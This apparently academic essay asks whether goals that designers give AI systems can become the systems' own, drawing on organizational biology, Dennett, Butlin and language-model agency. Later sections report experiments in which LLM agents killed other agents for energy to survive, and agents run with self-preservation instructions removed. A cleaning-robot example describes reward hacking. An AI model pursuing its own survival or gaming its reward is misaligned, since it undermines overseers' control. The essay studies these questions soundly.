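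Another answer is that other people help to maintain who we are. The striker is a comrade partly because others treat her as one, and they may remember her as a martyr long after she dies. Her fast could then sustain this identity while it destroys her body. But once she is dead, only other people's activity sustains the identity, so she is no longer maintaining herself. The movement lasts, and her death may serve it as a worker bee's sting serves the colony, but that would make fasting a norm of the movement and leave out what she was trying to do. A prisoner who fasted alone, with no movement to remember him, could still succeed or fail in his protest.

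Aims like these most plausibly depend on reasons. Suppose the striker fasts because she thinks that a prison policy is unjust and that her death may help to end it. To change her mind, we would have to dispute one of those beliefs or persuade her that her life matters more. Telling her that her body needs food would not help. She chose the aim by which her protest succeeds or fails, but whether she ought to have chosen it depends on reasons, not on her metabolism or her determination.

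Organizational theorists hoped to explain norms without assuming any, but this answer appeals to reasons and so leaves some norms unexplained. It also means that an aim can be a person's own even if it doesn't help keep that person in existence. The theorists could still hold, in the spirit of Jonas, that only a being that has to keep itself alive can care about anything, and so have aims. Self-maintenance would then determine which things can have aims, but not what those aims are.

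A hunger strike is compatible with this weaker view, because the striker is alive and risking her life. But the argument from conditions of existence doesn't support the view, since that argument concerns what a system needs to last, not what it needs to care about something. It would also follow from the weaker view that a machine that doesn't maintain itself has no aims of its own, so the view needs a separate defence.

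## Can a goal given by a designer become the system's own?

If only a being that keeps itself alive can have aims of its own, machines seem to have none, because people build them, decide what they are for and repair them when they break. It isn't obvious which of these facts matters. If people built a goal into a system that then kept itself going without their help, the goal would have come from them but might no longer depend on them.

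### Machines and other people's ends

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues that organisms are intrinsically purposive and machines only extrinsically so. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The makers or users of a machine choose the end it works towards, and they benefit when it works.
2. They also put its parts together and decide when a part needs replacing.
3. An organism produces and repairs its own parts, and its activity serves no purpose beyond maintaining its own organization.
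4. So makers and users set the standard for a machine, whereas an organism's standard comes from the organism.

On Nicholson's view, then, a whole machine has a function but a whole organism doesn't. In an example Nicholson borrows from McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, and the elephant itself has no further function. An air conditioner's pump helps the air conditioner work, which is good for its owner.

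Machines that steer themselves look like an exception. A torpedo, for example, can follow a moving ship. Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in 1950 that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, we would have to say that both had the same kind of purpose. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later appeared to excrete it. The duck influenced debates about digestion until someone examined it after Vaucanson's death and found that the grain never reached the tail, which an operator had loaded with fake excrement beforehand.

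Nicholson distinguishes organisms from machines by what happens when their activity stops. A torpedo or thermostat still exists after someone switches it off, but an organism usually falls apart. Frozen bacteria are an exception, since laboratories can revive them after years, but they depend on their own activity again once they thaw.

A machine can still really fail. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, points out that a car may fail to start just because it is old. It is then a malfunctioning car, although its designers did everything they should have, so "the car ought to start" doesn't just mean that they ought to have built it better. Vaesen thinks such norms are conditional on a role. For example, if a machine is to count as an adding machine, it ought to give eleven for seven and four. That seems right, but the machine has the role only because people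 want sums done, so the norm is still derived.

### Where a goal came from and what sustains it

Nicholson's premises mix facts about the past with facts about the present. People chose the machine's end and assembled it, and people also go on using and repairing it. With ordinary machines these facts go together, so we rarely have to ask which of them makes the goal derived. There are two ways to read the argument:

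- On the *origin reading*, a goal is derived because someone outside the system put it there.
- On the *sustaining reading*, a goal is derived because it sets a standard only for as long as someone outside wants something from the system.

Kant's watch has a purpose because the watchmaker first had an idea of the watch, which suggests that a goal's origin determines whether it is the system's own. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that organizational theorists reinterpret Kant's intrinsic purposiveness as something that can arise causally within a living system. If so, whether a system has purposes of its own should depend on how the causes within it are arranged now, not on whether anyone had an idea of the system beforehand.

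The readings disagree only about systems for which origin and maintenance come apart.

| | Helps to maintain itself | Does nothing to maintain itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed it | wild bacterium; flame started by lightning | rock |
| Somebody designed it | synthetic cell built to order | thermostat |

A wild bacterium and a thermostat differ both in whether they were designed and in whether they maintain themselves, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The flame is a little more useful, because it would need fuel and oxygen even if someone had lit it to cook. Its cooking purpose would then be derived, but its need for oxygen would not. Under the stricter definition of closure, however, the flame has no intrinsic norms, so the synthetic cell is the better test.

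### A cell built to order

Suppose engineers assemble a cell from purified chemicals, and it then takes in food, makes its own enzymes and replaces the fats in its membrane. Nicholson says such a cell would act on its own behalf and by its own norms, despite its artificial origin, and doesn't count being natural or artificial among the important differences between organisms and machines. So even a leading defender of the derivation argument rejects the origin reading.

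Nicholson was writing about the possibility of building a living cell. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute replaced a cell's genome with a synthetic copy of a natural one, and some people hailed this as artificial life. Nicholson objected that this was far from building a living cell, since the researchers had used an existing one.

In *Organism and Artifact* (2013), the philosopher Sune Holm considers the case in which engineers build a living thing. He calls designed living things "Paley organisms", after William Paley, the theologian who inferred a designer from the intricacy of living things. Holm argues that theories based on history give a poor account of the functions of these organisms' parts, and defends an organizational theory instead.

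Unlike Swampman, a Paley organism is designed, so a selectionist can say that its makers' plans give its parts functions from the first day. The synthetic cell's membrane would have the function of holding the cell together because the engineers meant it to. But if they had meant it to burst after an hour, as a demonstration, then on this account a membrane that burst on time would be working properly, and the selectionist could say nothing more. Organizational theorists can add that the cell needed an intact membrane, whatever the engineers intended. This is an advantage of their view, at least for anyone who already accepts that such a need is a norm.

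However, the cell can have norms of its own without adopting the goal for which the engineers built it. If they built it to make insulin, it uses energy and materials to do so and gets nothing back. Nicholson describes farm animals and genetically modified organisms similarly: people "hijack" their activity and so give them functions they wouldn't otherwise have. Making insulin would be one of these added functions, and a derived one.

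A cell engineered to make insulin has little need to do so, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that these cells divide once an hour, and that mutants unable to make insulin grow ten per cent faster because they keep the materials they would have used for it. If one cell in a million is a mutant at the start, mutants will make up half the culture after about 200 hours, or just over eight days. The culture is then failing by the engineers' standard, although each mutant is doing well.

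Suppose engineers want a cell that breaks down spilled oil, and they build one that lives on oil. Breaking down oil gives the cell the energy to make its enzymes and membrane, so even if the engineers lose interest in oil spills, the cell still has to digest oil or die. On any organizational account, the goal they chose has become the cell's own, because they made the cell depend on it. The cell doesn't inherit their reasons for choosing it, though. They want clean water, and if that required the cell to stop digesting oil while some remained, their standard would conflict with the cell's.

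A simpler method would be to make people's approval a condition of survival. A technician could feed only the flasks that produce enough insulin. Each cell would then have to make insulin to stay alive, and the insulin would help maintain the machinery that makes it. This loop runs through the technician, as the loop for the sound of a heart ran through a doctor, and the conditions that Mossio and colleagues set out in 2009 are loose enough to admit it. But if the company stops selling insulin, the technician will stop requiring it, and the cells will no longer need to make any. The requirement depends on what people want, so it is derived on the sustaining reading. The same is true of a thermostat that its owner would throw away if it stopped working.

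### Dennett's sleeper

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the contrast between people and machines with a thought experiment in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate in a capsule until then. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could fix it in a well-chosen spot, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if the spot became dangerous. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid threats.

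Since you will be asleep, the robot has to set its own subsidiary goals. It will also have to compete or cooperate with robots that other people have built for the same purpose. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you and do something else.

Most people would say that the purposes of a robot you designed are really yours. Dennett accepts this and argues that your own purposes are derived in the same way, because natural selection designed you to preserve your genes, which can't act quickly or with knowledge in their own interests. He is mainly concerned with *intentionality*, the way thoughts and sentences are about something, but he thinks that what a thought is about depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) quotes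 Dennett's remark that a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about anything than one on paper. Philosophers dismissed his suggestion as too radical, and Dennett (1994) answered in *Postscript, 1994* that the biology behind it wasn't even controversial.

Nanay is less sure of the biology in Dennett's argument, which requires that selection explain why people have minds like ours. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates. On his view, an animal has a useful trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and the deaths of relatives that lacked the trait don't help explain why the animal has it. This resembles Garson's doubt about particular zebras. Neander replies that selection repeated over many generations does help explain traits, because it affects which animals the next mutation can occur in.

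Even if Dennett won that dispute, his conclusion might not follow. As Nanay also notes, selection could partly explain our purposes without making them derived. Organizational theorists can explain this by pointing out that selection has no intentions from which our norms could derive. Saying what genes are "for" or what selection "designed" is useful shorthand, but nobody could make your heart's failure stop mattering to your survival by changing their mind.

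On the organizational account, the robot belongs in the same part of the table as the synthetic cell if it finds its own energy and repairs itself for four centuries. *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997), another of Dennett's essays, describes human beings as "self-sustaining" mechanisms and argues that a different design process is no deep objection to a robot being conscious. Organizational theorists could agree about the design process, and would add that people and the robot have norms of their own because they sustain themselves.

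This works well for the robot's need for energy but not for its mission. If the capsule breaks in year 200 and you die, the robot can carry on, perhaps more easily without the load. It never needed to protect you in order to exist. But people don't need many of their own purposes in order to exist either, such as protesting by hunger strike or proving a theorem. So organizational theorists have a good answer to the claim that human purposes are derived, but they haven't shown that our purposes are intrinsic in a way that the robot's mission could not be. Dennett seems to be right that people and robots are in a similar position here.

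People can also act against what selection favoured, for instance by using contraception. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that a machine that came to understand itself might similarly disregard the goals we gave it. This would show that it was no longer bound by its makers' goal, but not that its new goal was its own, because a robot that abandons you after listening to another robot may only have replaced one outsider's goal with another's.

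### What training adds

In the cases so far, the designers knew what goal they were giving the system. Engineers who train a system usually choose examples, or a way of scoring its behaviour, and let an automatic procedure adjust the system until it does well. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training can create norms, much as natural selection does. Training a neural network preserves combinations of connection strengths that have the right effects and changes those that don't. A part of the network may therefore be there because of what it did, as selectionists say hearts are.

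On a selectionist account, including Garson's generalized version, training can give part of a network a function that nobody intended. Suppose engineers train a network to recognize wolves, and nearly all the wolves in their photographs are standing on snow. Part of the network comes to respond to snow, and training preserves that response because it improves the score. Detecting snow is then that part's function, even if the engineers never find out.

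But having a function isn't the same as having a goal, since a heart has a function and no goals. Butlin thinks that whether an AI system has goals as well as functions depends on the kind of training it gets. In *supervised learning*, which is how the wolf detector learns, the system receives an input, produces an output and gets the correct answer to compare it with. The detector's output for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to do something now for the sake of something later.

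In *reinforcement learning*, the system gets only a number, its reward, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. A common method keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow in total if the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

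A robot is outside a closed room with a reward of 10 inside. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all the robot's estimates start at zero, and it corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door and enters, opening the door earns nothing, so the estimate for opening stays at zero. Entering earns 10, so the estimate for entering rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, it again earns nothing, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for opening rises to 9, so the robot will open the door because of what that leads to, rather than take another action that earns 2 immediately.

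Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value* and uses it to define agency. A system is an agent if it produces some outputs selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs, and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on its history as well as its present behaviour. If engineers used supervised learning to train a second robot to copy the first one's every move, Butlin would deny that the copy is an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to what opening a door leads to. A robot whose engineers switch off its learning remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does.

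Suppose engineers want a clean floor and reward a cleaning robot for each gram of dust it picks up. The robot learns to tip its dust out and pick it up again. On Butlin's account, it has acquired a goal, roughly to pick up as much dust as possible, and it fails by that standard whenever it leaves dust on the floor. The standard comes from the robot's learning history, much as a heart's function comes from a history of selection. The goal isn't derived from what the engineers want, because they didn't want the robot to tip out dust and pick it up again. It also isn't intrinsic in the organizational sense, because the robot would last just as long if it never picked up any dust.

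By Butlin's standard, the goal can be the robot's own even though the engineers caused it by choosing the reward. If they stopped caring about dust, the training would still explain what the robot does, and the robot would still succeed or fail by that standard.

Training looks a little like self-maintenance. While it is under way, connections persist because of what they make the robot do, as a habit persists because the animal exercises it. But the robot does nothing to maintain the learning procedure or the computer that runs it, which are more like the pumps that keep a chemist's mixture going. Even this resemblance disappears once the engineers switch the learning off, because the connections then stay the same whatever the robot does.

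### Do users' intentions fix what the parts are for?

Some philosophers think a system's functions do not come from its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that a system instead has *deployment functions*, which are the things people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company uses to answer questions has the function of answering questions, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word of a text. The function of a part is whatever it does to help the system perform its deployment function.

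Engineers often don't know what the parts of a trained network do, and Hurshman (2024) concludes that such parts can't get functions from anyone's intentions. The conference paper offers Roman concrete as a counterexample. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these minerals, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming plates because the plates helped it do so.

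This is a convincing answer to Hurshman, and it fits the way engineers talk when something they use breaks. Because the system is supposed to achieve what people use it for, deployment functions also explain how a part can malfunction, which Cummins's theory couldn't do. The paper's main argument against training history is that researchers who study the insides of networks want to know how the parts contribute to present tasks. They often do, but they also want to predict what a system will do in situations its users never considered. If the wolf detector goes wrong in a zoo in July, it helps to know that training preserved a part because the part responded to snow. We could keep both notions of function and use them for different questions.

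Deployment functions depend on what people intend, so they are derived norms, not the system's own. They can change while the machine stays the same. If one company uses a network to find wolves and another uses an identical copy to find snow, the network's snow detector may be a nuisance for the first company and the most important part for the second.

### What would follow for machine interests

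If a machine had goals of its own, we might have to ask whether frustrating them would harm it. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, distinguishes *psychological interests*, which require a capacity for attitudes such as liking or minding something, from *teleo interests*, which a thing has because it is organized towards ends. A maple tree has a teleo interest in water even though it doesn't mind being dry. Basl argues that if organisms without feelings have teleo interests, machines have them too.

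An obvious objection to saying that a machine has ends of its own is that its ends are derivative. Basl distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that the machine exists only because we have a use for it. The same is true of a field of corn, yet a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. The second is that we can explain the machine's ends only by mentioning what its designers intended. But we can't fully explain why dogs are as they are without mentioning what early people intended, and someone whose parents shaped her choice of career still has an interest in being promoted.

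These are good arguments against the origin reading, but they support the case for machine interests less than Basl thinks. The abandoned corn still needs water because it will die without it, and the child has preferences that her parents can no longer remove by changing their minds. In both cases something in the present system sustains the interest, and we would have to find a counterpart in the machine. An abandoned computer doesn't need to compute, since it will last just as long whether it works or not. Basl can point to the machine's design, because he derives an organism's ends from past selection and an artefact's from past intentions, but someone who rejects that view of organisms has no reason to extend it to machines.

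Basl thinks a machine could have ends of its own, but that these teleo interests wouldn't matter much in practice, because they give way whenever they conflict with a legitimate psychological interest. For example, people may have themselves sterilized, even though this frustrates the ends of their reproductive organs. Scientists may grow and destroy a million trees to learn about the origins of plant life, if nobody else suffers for it. Basl concludes that we may recycle our computers "with impunity", but that this would change for machines that had attitudes.

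Moosavi, whose work on natural goodness drew on organizational functions, reaches a similar practical conclusion from a stronger claim. In *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?*, she argues that something can be owed moral consideration for its own sake only if it has a good of its own. Ordinary artefacts don't have one. She accepts that a machine could have one in principle, but sees no reason to think that advances in machine learning will bring machines any closer. Her argument fits the case of the cleaning robot, whose learning changed what it pursued but didn't make anything good or bad for it.

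A goal might belong to a machine in a way that neither self-maintenance nor training history captures. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The hunger striker's aim seemed hers because it depended on reasons she could reconsider. A machine that could reconsider its goal in that way, and not only the means to it, might own the goal without maintaining itself. But searching ahead for the most rewarding action takes the reward as given, so it isn't enough on its own.

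### When a given goal would be the system's own

The accounts give different conditions for a goal to be a system's own. The table lists what would have to be true under each account for picking up dust to be the cleaning robot's own goal.

| Account | Condition on a goal that designers gave | What the cleaning robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation argument, origin reading | None would be enough | – |
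| Christensen and Bickhard | Pursuing it helps to maintain the system, which does enough of that work itself | To burn the dust for power and do much of its own upkeep |
| Mossio and colleagues | The parts that pursue it help to maintain the system's other constraints, which maintain those parts in return | To use that power to rebuild its brushes, motors and other parts |
| Bich | The same, and a dedicated subsystem regulates the pursuit | Also to have a controller that it maintains and that starts or stops the collecting as its needs change |
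| Barandiaran, on viability | Pursuing it keeps the system from ceasing to exist, at the rate its state requires | To depend on its own activity, and to collect dust fast enough when power runs low |
| Barandiaran and Rama | It belongs to a web of habits that depend on one another and last only through exercise | To lose its routines if it stopped using them, with dust-collecting helping to hold the rest together |
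| Butlin | Learning that was sensitive to instrumental value shaped the system to pursue it | Nothing more |
| Deployment functions | None would be enough, because the standard depends on people's intentions | – |

Butlin's condition is by far the easiest to meet, but it gives the robot a goal only in the sense that its learning explains its actions and sets a standard for them. The organizational conditions require much more. The robot's designers could in principle meet them on purpose, but they would have to give up some control, because a robot that depended on dust to maintain itself would still need dust after its owners wanted it to stop.

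## Do present AI systems meet the conditions?

Many AI systems now work for hours or days towards goals that people give them. Most of these contain a *language model*, a large neural network that engineers train to continue text. The trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers that set the strengths of the network's connections. A computer uses these weights to extend a text one word, or part of a word, at a time. In an *agent*, another program runs the model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and adds the results to the model's text.

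Developers also train many language models with reinforcement learning, so on Butlin's account some of them probably have goals already. The organizational conditions are much harder to meet.

### Language models and the definition of an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not autonomous agents, a verdict they kept when they revised the paper in March 2026. They use a definition from 2009, on which an agent must have

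- *individuality*: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings,
- *normativity*: its self-production gives it norms, and it is sensitive to them, and
- *interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. The definition includes asymmetry to exclude cases like a nurse caring for a patient. The care serves the patient's norms, but the nurse provides it, so it isn't the patient's action.

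Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't affect it. Its weights are the same after a million conversations as before the first. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the text changes with every word, the weights are a fixed set of operations, and the chips last equally long whatever they compute. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

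On normativity, they note that nothing a model does puts it at risk, and that engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduces. They add that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't otherwise. This evidence is now weak, because developers train "reasoning" models to check their own work, but the argument doesn't need it. A thermostat also corrects its errors, and a model that caught every mistake would still be meeting a standard that its existence doesn't depend on.

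Barandiaran and Almendros think language models only partly fail the asymmetry condition. A model does nothing until it receives text, but each word it adds becomes part of what it responds to next. An agent with memory, plans and tools can therefore keep working long after a single instruction. Agents have become much better at this, so it would be odd to call them merely reactive. The case that they don't meet the conditions now depends on the other two.

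Barandiaran and Almendros suggest describing language models as "a library-that-talks" rather than as agents. People wrote the texts in the library for their own purposes, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful speech, but on this view the model has no purpose of its own in producing it.

They don't require an individual to have a metabolism. Like Barandiaran and Rama, they allow that a network of habits might be enough to make something an individual. But using a language model doesn't maintain its weights.

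### Making oneself and running a program

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the fact that organisms manufacture themselves. In his view, the most basic goal of any organism is to keep doing this. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, objective, data and computer from people, so he concludes that its goals always come from outside.

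The answer depends partly on where a goal came from. If a goal that people chose can become a system's own, as it did for the cell that lives on oil, then the algorithm's continued dependence on people for everything it runs on matters more than the fact that they supplied its objective.

Jaeger also argues that algorithms manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols mean, that computers keep software separate from hardware while organisms integrate the two, and that algorithms deal only with problems someone has already defined. He concludes that no algorithm could be an agent, even inside a robot, and he expected AI to remain narrow. Progress since 2023 counts against that forecast, but not against the argument from self-manufacture, which isn't about how well a system performs.

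Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, combine both kinds of argument in a case against *computationalism*, the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. Their argument from organization begins with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that organisms are *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that organisms produce all the things, such as enzymes, that bring about their processes. Bishop and Nasuto use autopoiesis to describe how cells achieve this closure, and Bickhard's theory to explain why systems that achieve it have norms.

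Bishop and Nasuto's argument about computation uses a simple electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. If we take 5 volts to mean "true", the gate computes "and". If we take 0 volts to mean "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. The physical facts don't determine which of these it computes. They conclude that computation depends on an observer, so it can't give a system norms of its own.

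The argument from organization would not apply to a robot that mined its own materials, built its own chips and replaced them as they wore out. The argument about computation still would, because we could read the robot's voltages in either way. But the robot would need new chips however we read its voltages. So even if the argument about computation is sound, it shows only that computation alone can't give a system norms, not that a machine that computes has none. Bishop and Nasuto similarly accept that an artificial system with the right physical organization could be conscious.

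The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai has objected that the causes at work inside a machine do not need an observer, even though a description does. Bishop and Nasuto answer that someone still has to decide which machines share the right causal organization. But this reasoning would also count against their own view, because someone has to decide which systems are closed in Rosen's sense, and they want that closure to be a fact about the organism.

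They also cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that closure to efficient causation is all or nothing, and infer that nobody could reach it by adding parts to a machine. But adding parts can still produce an all-or-nothing property. A ring of people holding hands is either closed or open, and one more person may be enough to close it.

No present computer comes close to making its own chips, so the argument from organization is enough to conclude that present AI systems do not meet the conditions, without any claim about computation as such.

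### What a reward shares with a norm

A system that learns from reward can do well or badly by a signal it receives as it acts, so it may seem closer to meeting the conditions than one that only continues text. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system itself.

| System | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
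|---|---|---|
| Supervised learner | It doesn't; it needs someone else's correct answers | People who label the examples |
| Planning program | By checking whether it has met a fixed goal | Designers or users |
| Thermostat | By how far it is from its target now | Designers or users |
| Reinforcement learner | By what its behaviour leads to over time | Designers, through the reward |
| Organism | By how its behaviour affects what it needs | Its need to maintain itself |

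Like a norm, a reward lets the learner treat an action as a mistake because of what happened much later, which a thermostat can't do. But the learner has no need for the reward apart from the role that designers gave the reward. Some researchers have tried to make the criteria less external, for example by rewarding a system for getting better at predicting its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton think this helps but falls short of norms that come from the system's own organization.

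An obvious next step is to reward a robot for staying in working order. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims 2022) describes an agent that recognizes threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to stop them from damaging it. Sims thinks its intelligence lacks *self-concern*, a tendency to bring about states in which the system can go on maintaining itself. He suggests that machines might acquire self-concern through processes that work like those of living things but need not be biological.

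Suppose engineers reward a robot for keeping its battery charged. It learns to return to its charger in time, and its reward now tracks something it needs to keep moving. If they reward an empty battery instead, it will learn to drain its battery. Its reward and its need for power are therefore different standards, just as sweetness and food were for the bacterium in the sweetened water. Even the need for power isn't the kind of need the organizational accounts require, because a robot with a flat battery still exists and will work again when someone charges it. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills practiced. Keeping the hardware intact seems closest to the organizational accounts, since they require a system to help maintain the parts it depends on.

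### Agents that kill for energy

If a machine tried to stay alive without being told to, many people would take this as evidence that it had something at stake. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such behaviour in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid in which some squares held energy. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stay put. They could also send messages, share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. An agent that ran out of energy "died", meaning the simulation removed it from the grid. The prompt described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

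When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. In a run with the small model GPT-4o-mini, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. In some trials they also called the situation a game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through lethal poison.

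| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed on the safe path | Obeyed when the path was lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
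| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive" before attacking. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, shared its energy in 83 per cent of the ordinary trials. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so one trial could shift a result by 17 points.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. This is plausible, since people often write about trying to stay alive. But the results don't look like a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials, yet walked into the poison every time it was told to. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when the prompt called the situation a game, even though that didn't change how quickly it would run out of energy.

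The models also had nothing to lose, because when an agent died, its symbol disappeared from the grid but the model's weights didn't change. So a system can act as if its survival were at stake without maintaining itself. Expressing concern about survival isn't necessary for self-maintenance either, since plants maintain themselves without it.

### Six agents on a budget

A computing bill is closer to a real condition of existence than a number on a grid is. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the open internet to test whether they could earn enough to cover their computing costs. The researchers reported on roughly the first twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, while the experiment was still running. Two of the agents used a Claude model, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model that ran locally. They had no assigned task, but they could post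 online, write programs, use payment services and talk to one another and to the researchers.

A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the researchers added other processes to provide it. Some of these turned the agent's experiences into a network of linked statements. Others reviewed its actions in words, without numerical reward, and revised files that described its identity and how it should act. The agent read these files when each session began, so it helped to write the instructions for its next session.

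For the agents, "continued existence" meant having money left. Every use of the language model reduced the budget, and an empty budget counted as death. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running on an allowance of $15 a day. Around the 79th day an agent called sami published a book of its own essays, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned by itself.

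The agents did adapt to their budget in some ways. Early on, sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily money on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and sami rewrote its description of itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Later the agents warned one another about scams and built a system to vouch for one another's identities. They also became easier to tell apart by what they wrote when nobody had messaged them, but not by how they wrote in conversation.

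It is hard to know how much of this came from the budget, because Masumori and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions. The software they started with included an instruction that agents were personal assistants and shouldn't pursue self-preservation. In late April they replaced it with one that described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. The agents then began to do much more on their own initiative, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from other causes. They also found that a model that is good at solving problems people set for it is much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to support itself. They don't claim that their agents achieve closure or autopoiesis.

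That seems right, and would be even if the agents had earned more. Although the researchers designed the agents around staying in existence, they also set the conditions for it. They chose the rule that an empty budget meant death, and when the money ran out, they added more instead of enforcing the rule. An agent's files would also have survived its death, so someone could have restarted it.

The memory network comes closer to the web of habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe, since the agent's experiences build it and its later behaviour depends on it. But a habit lasts because an animal exercises it, whereas in OpenLife a language model rates the connection between two memories based on their meaning. The researchers chose this method over one that strengthens connections through use.

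### An agent that pays its own way

Suppose a later agent succeeds where these failed. It writes product descriptions for online shops, earns $20 a day and spends $15 on computing. When its savings fall, it takes on duller work that pays better, much as a bacterium tumbles when the sugar runs low. Nobody else funds it, so it will shut down if it stops earning. We can find out whether it maintains itself by listing what it depends on.

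| Part | What it does | Who makes it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | determine what the model writes | an AI developer | a cloud company |
| Chips | run the model | chip manufacturers | the cloud company's technicians |
| Power | drives the chips | a power company | nobody, as the chips use it up |
| Accounts | let it earn and spend money | a bank and the cloud company | the same companies |
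| Basic code | runs the model and its tools | programmers | programmers |
| Notes and billing script | keep track of customers and pay the bills | the agent | the agent, on the cloud company's disks |

The parts meet C1 because each helps to keep the agent running, and they meet C3 because they do different things. C2 requires the agent's own organization to produce and maintain each part. The weights, chips, accounts and basic code fail C2, and so does the power, which isn't a constraint anyway. All of these are useful to the agent, as oxygen is to an animal, but they have no functions for it.

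Even if the agent pays for the chips, it doesn't maintain them. Its payment only gives the cloud company a reason to do so. If the agent goes bankrupt, the company will rent the same chips to someone else, and the same weights will go on serving other customers. Sims holds that the parts of an organism share a degree of "common fate". An animal's heart, for example, decays when the animal dies. The agent's chips and weights don't share its fate in this way.

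The notes and the script are a harder case. Suppose the notes explain how to repair the script whenever the bank changes its website, and the script pays for the disk space that holds the notes. Each then helps maintain the other, so both seem to meet all three conditions. Like the vigilance and the false belief in panic disorder, they form a small loop that depends on a much larger system. If a closed system must make its own material parts, neither loop qualifies. The stricter definition of closure probably excludes the agent's loop anyway, because the script helps the notes only through the cloud company. But anyone who accepts that panic disorder has norms of its own should be prepared to accept that the notes and the script have some too.

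On Christensen and Bickhard's account, the agent is more like the feedback howl of a public-address system than like a cell, because it does very little of the physical work that keeps it running.

The agent's need to earn money also differs from an animal's need for food because it depends on the cloud company's pricing. If the company ran the agent for free, the agent would still need power but would no longer need money.

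### Parasites and crops

One reply is that no organism makes everything it depends on. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. Maize can't scatter its own seeds, so it depends on farmers, who plant them only because they want maize. If depending on others disqualifies the agent, it seems to disqualify these organisms too.

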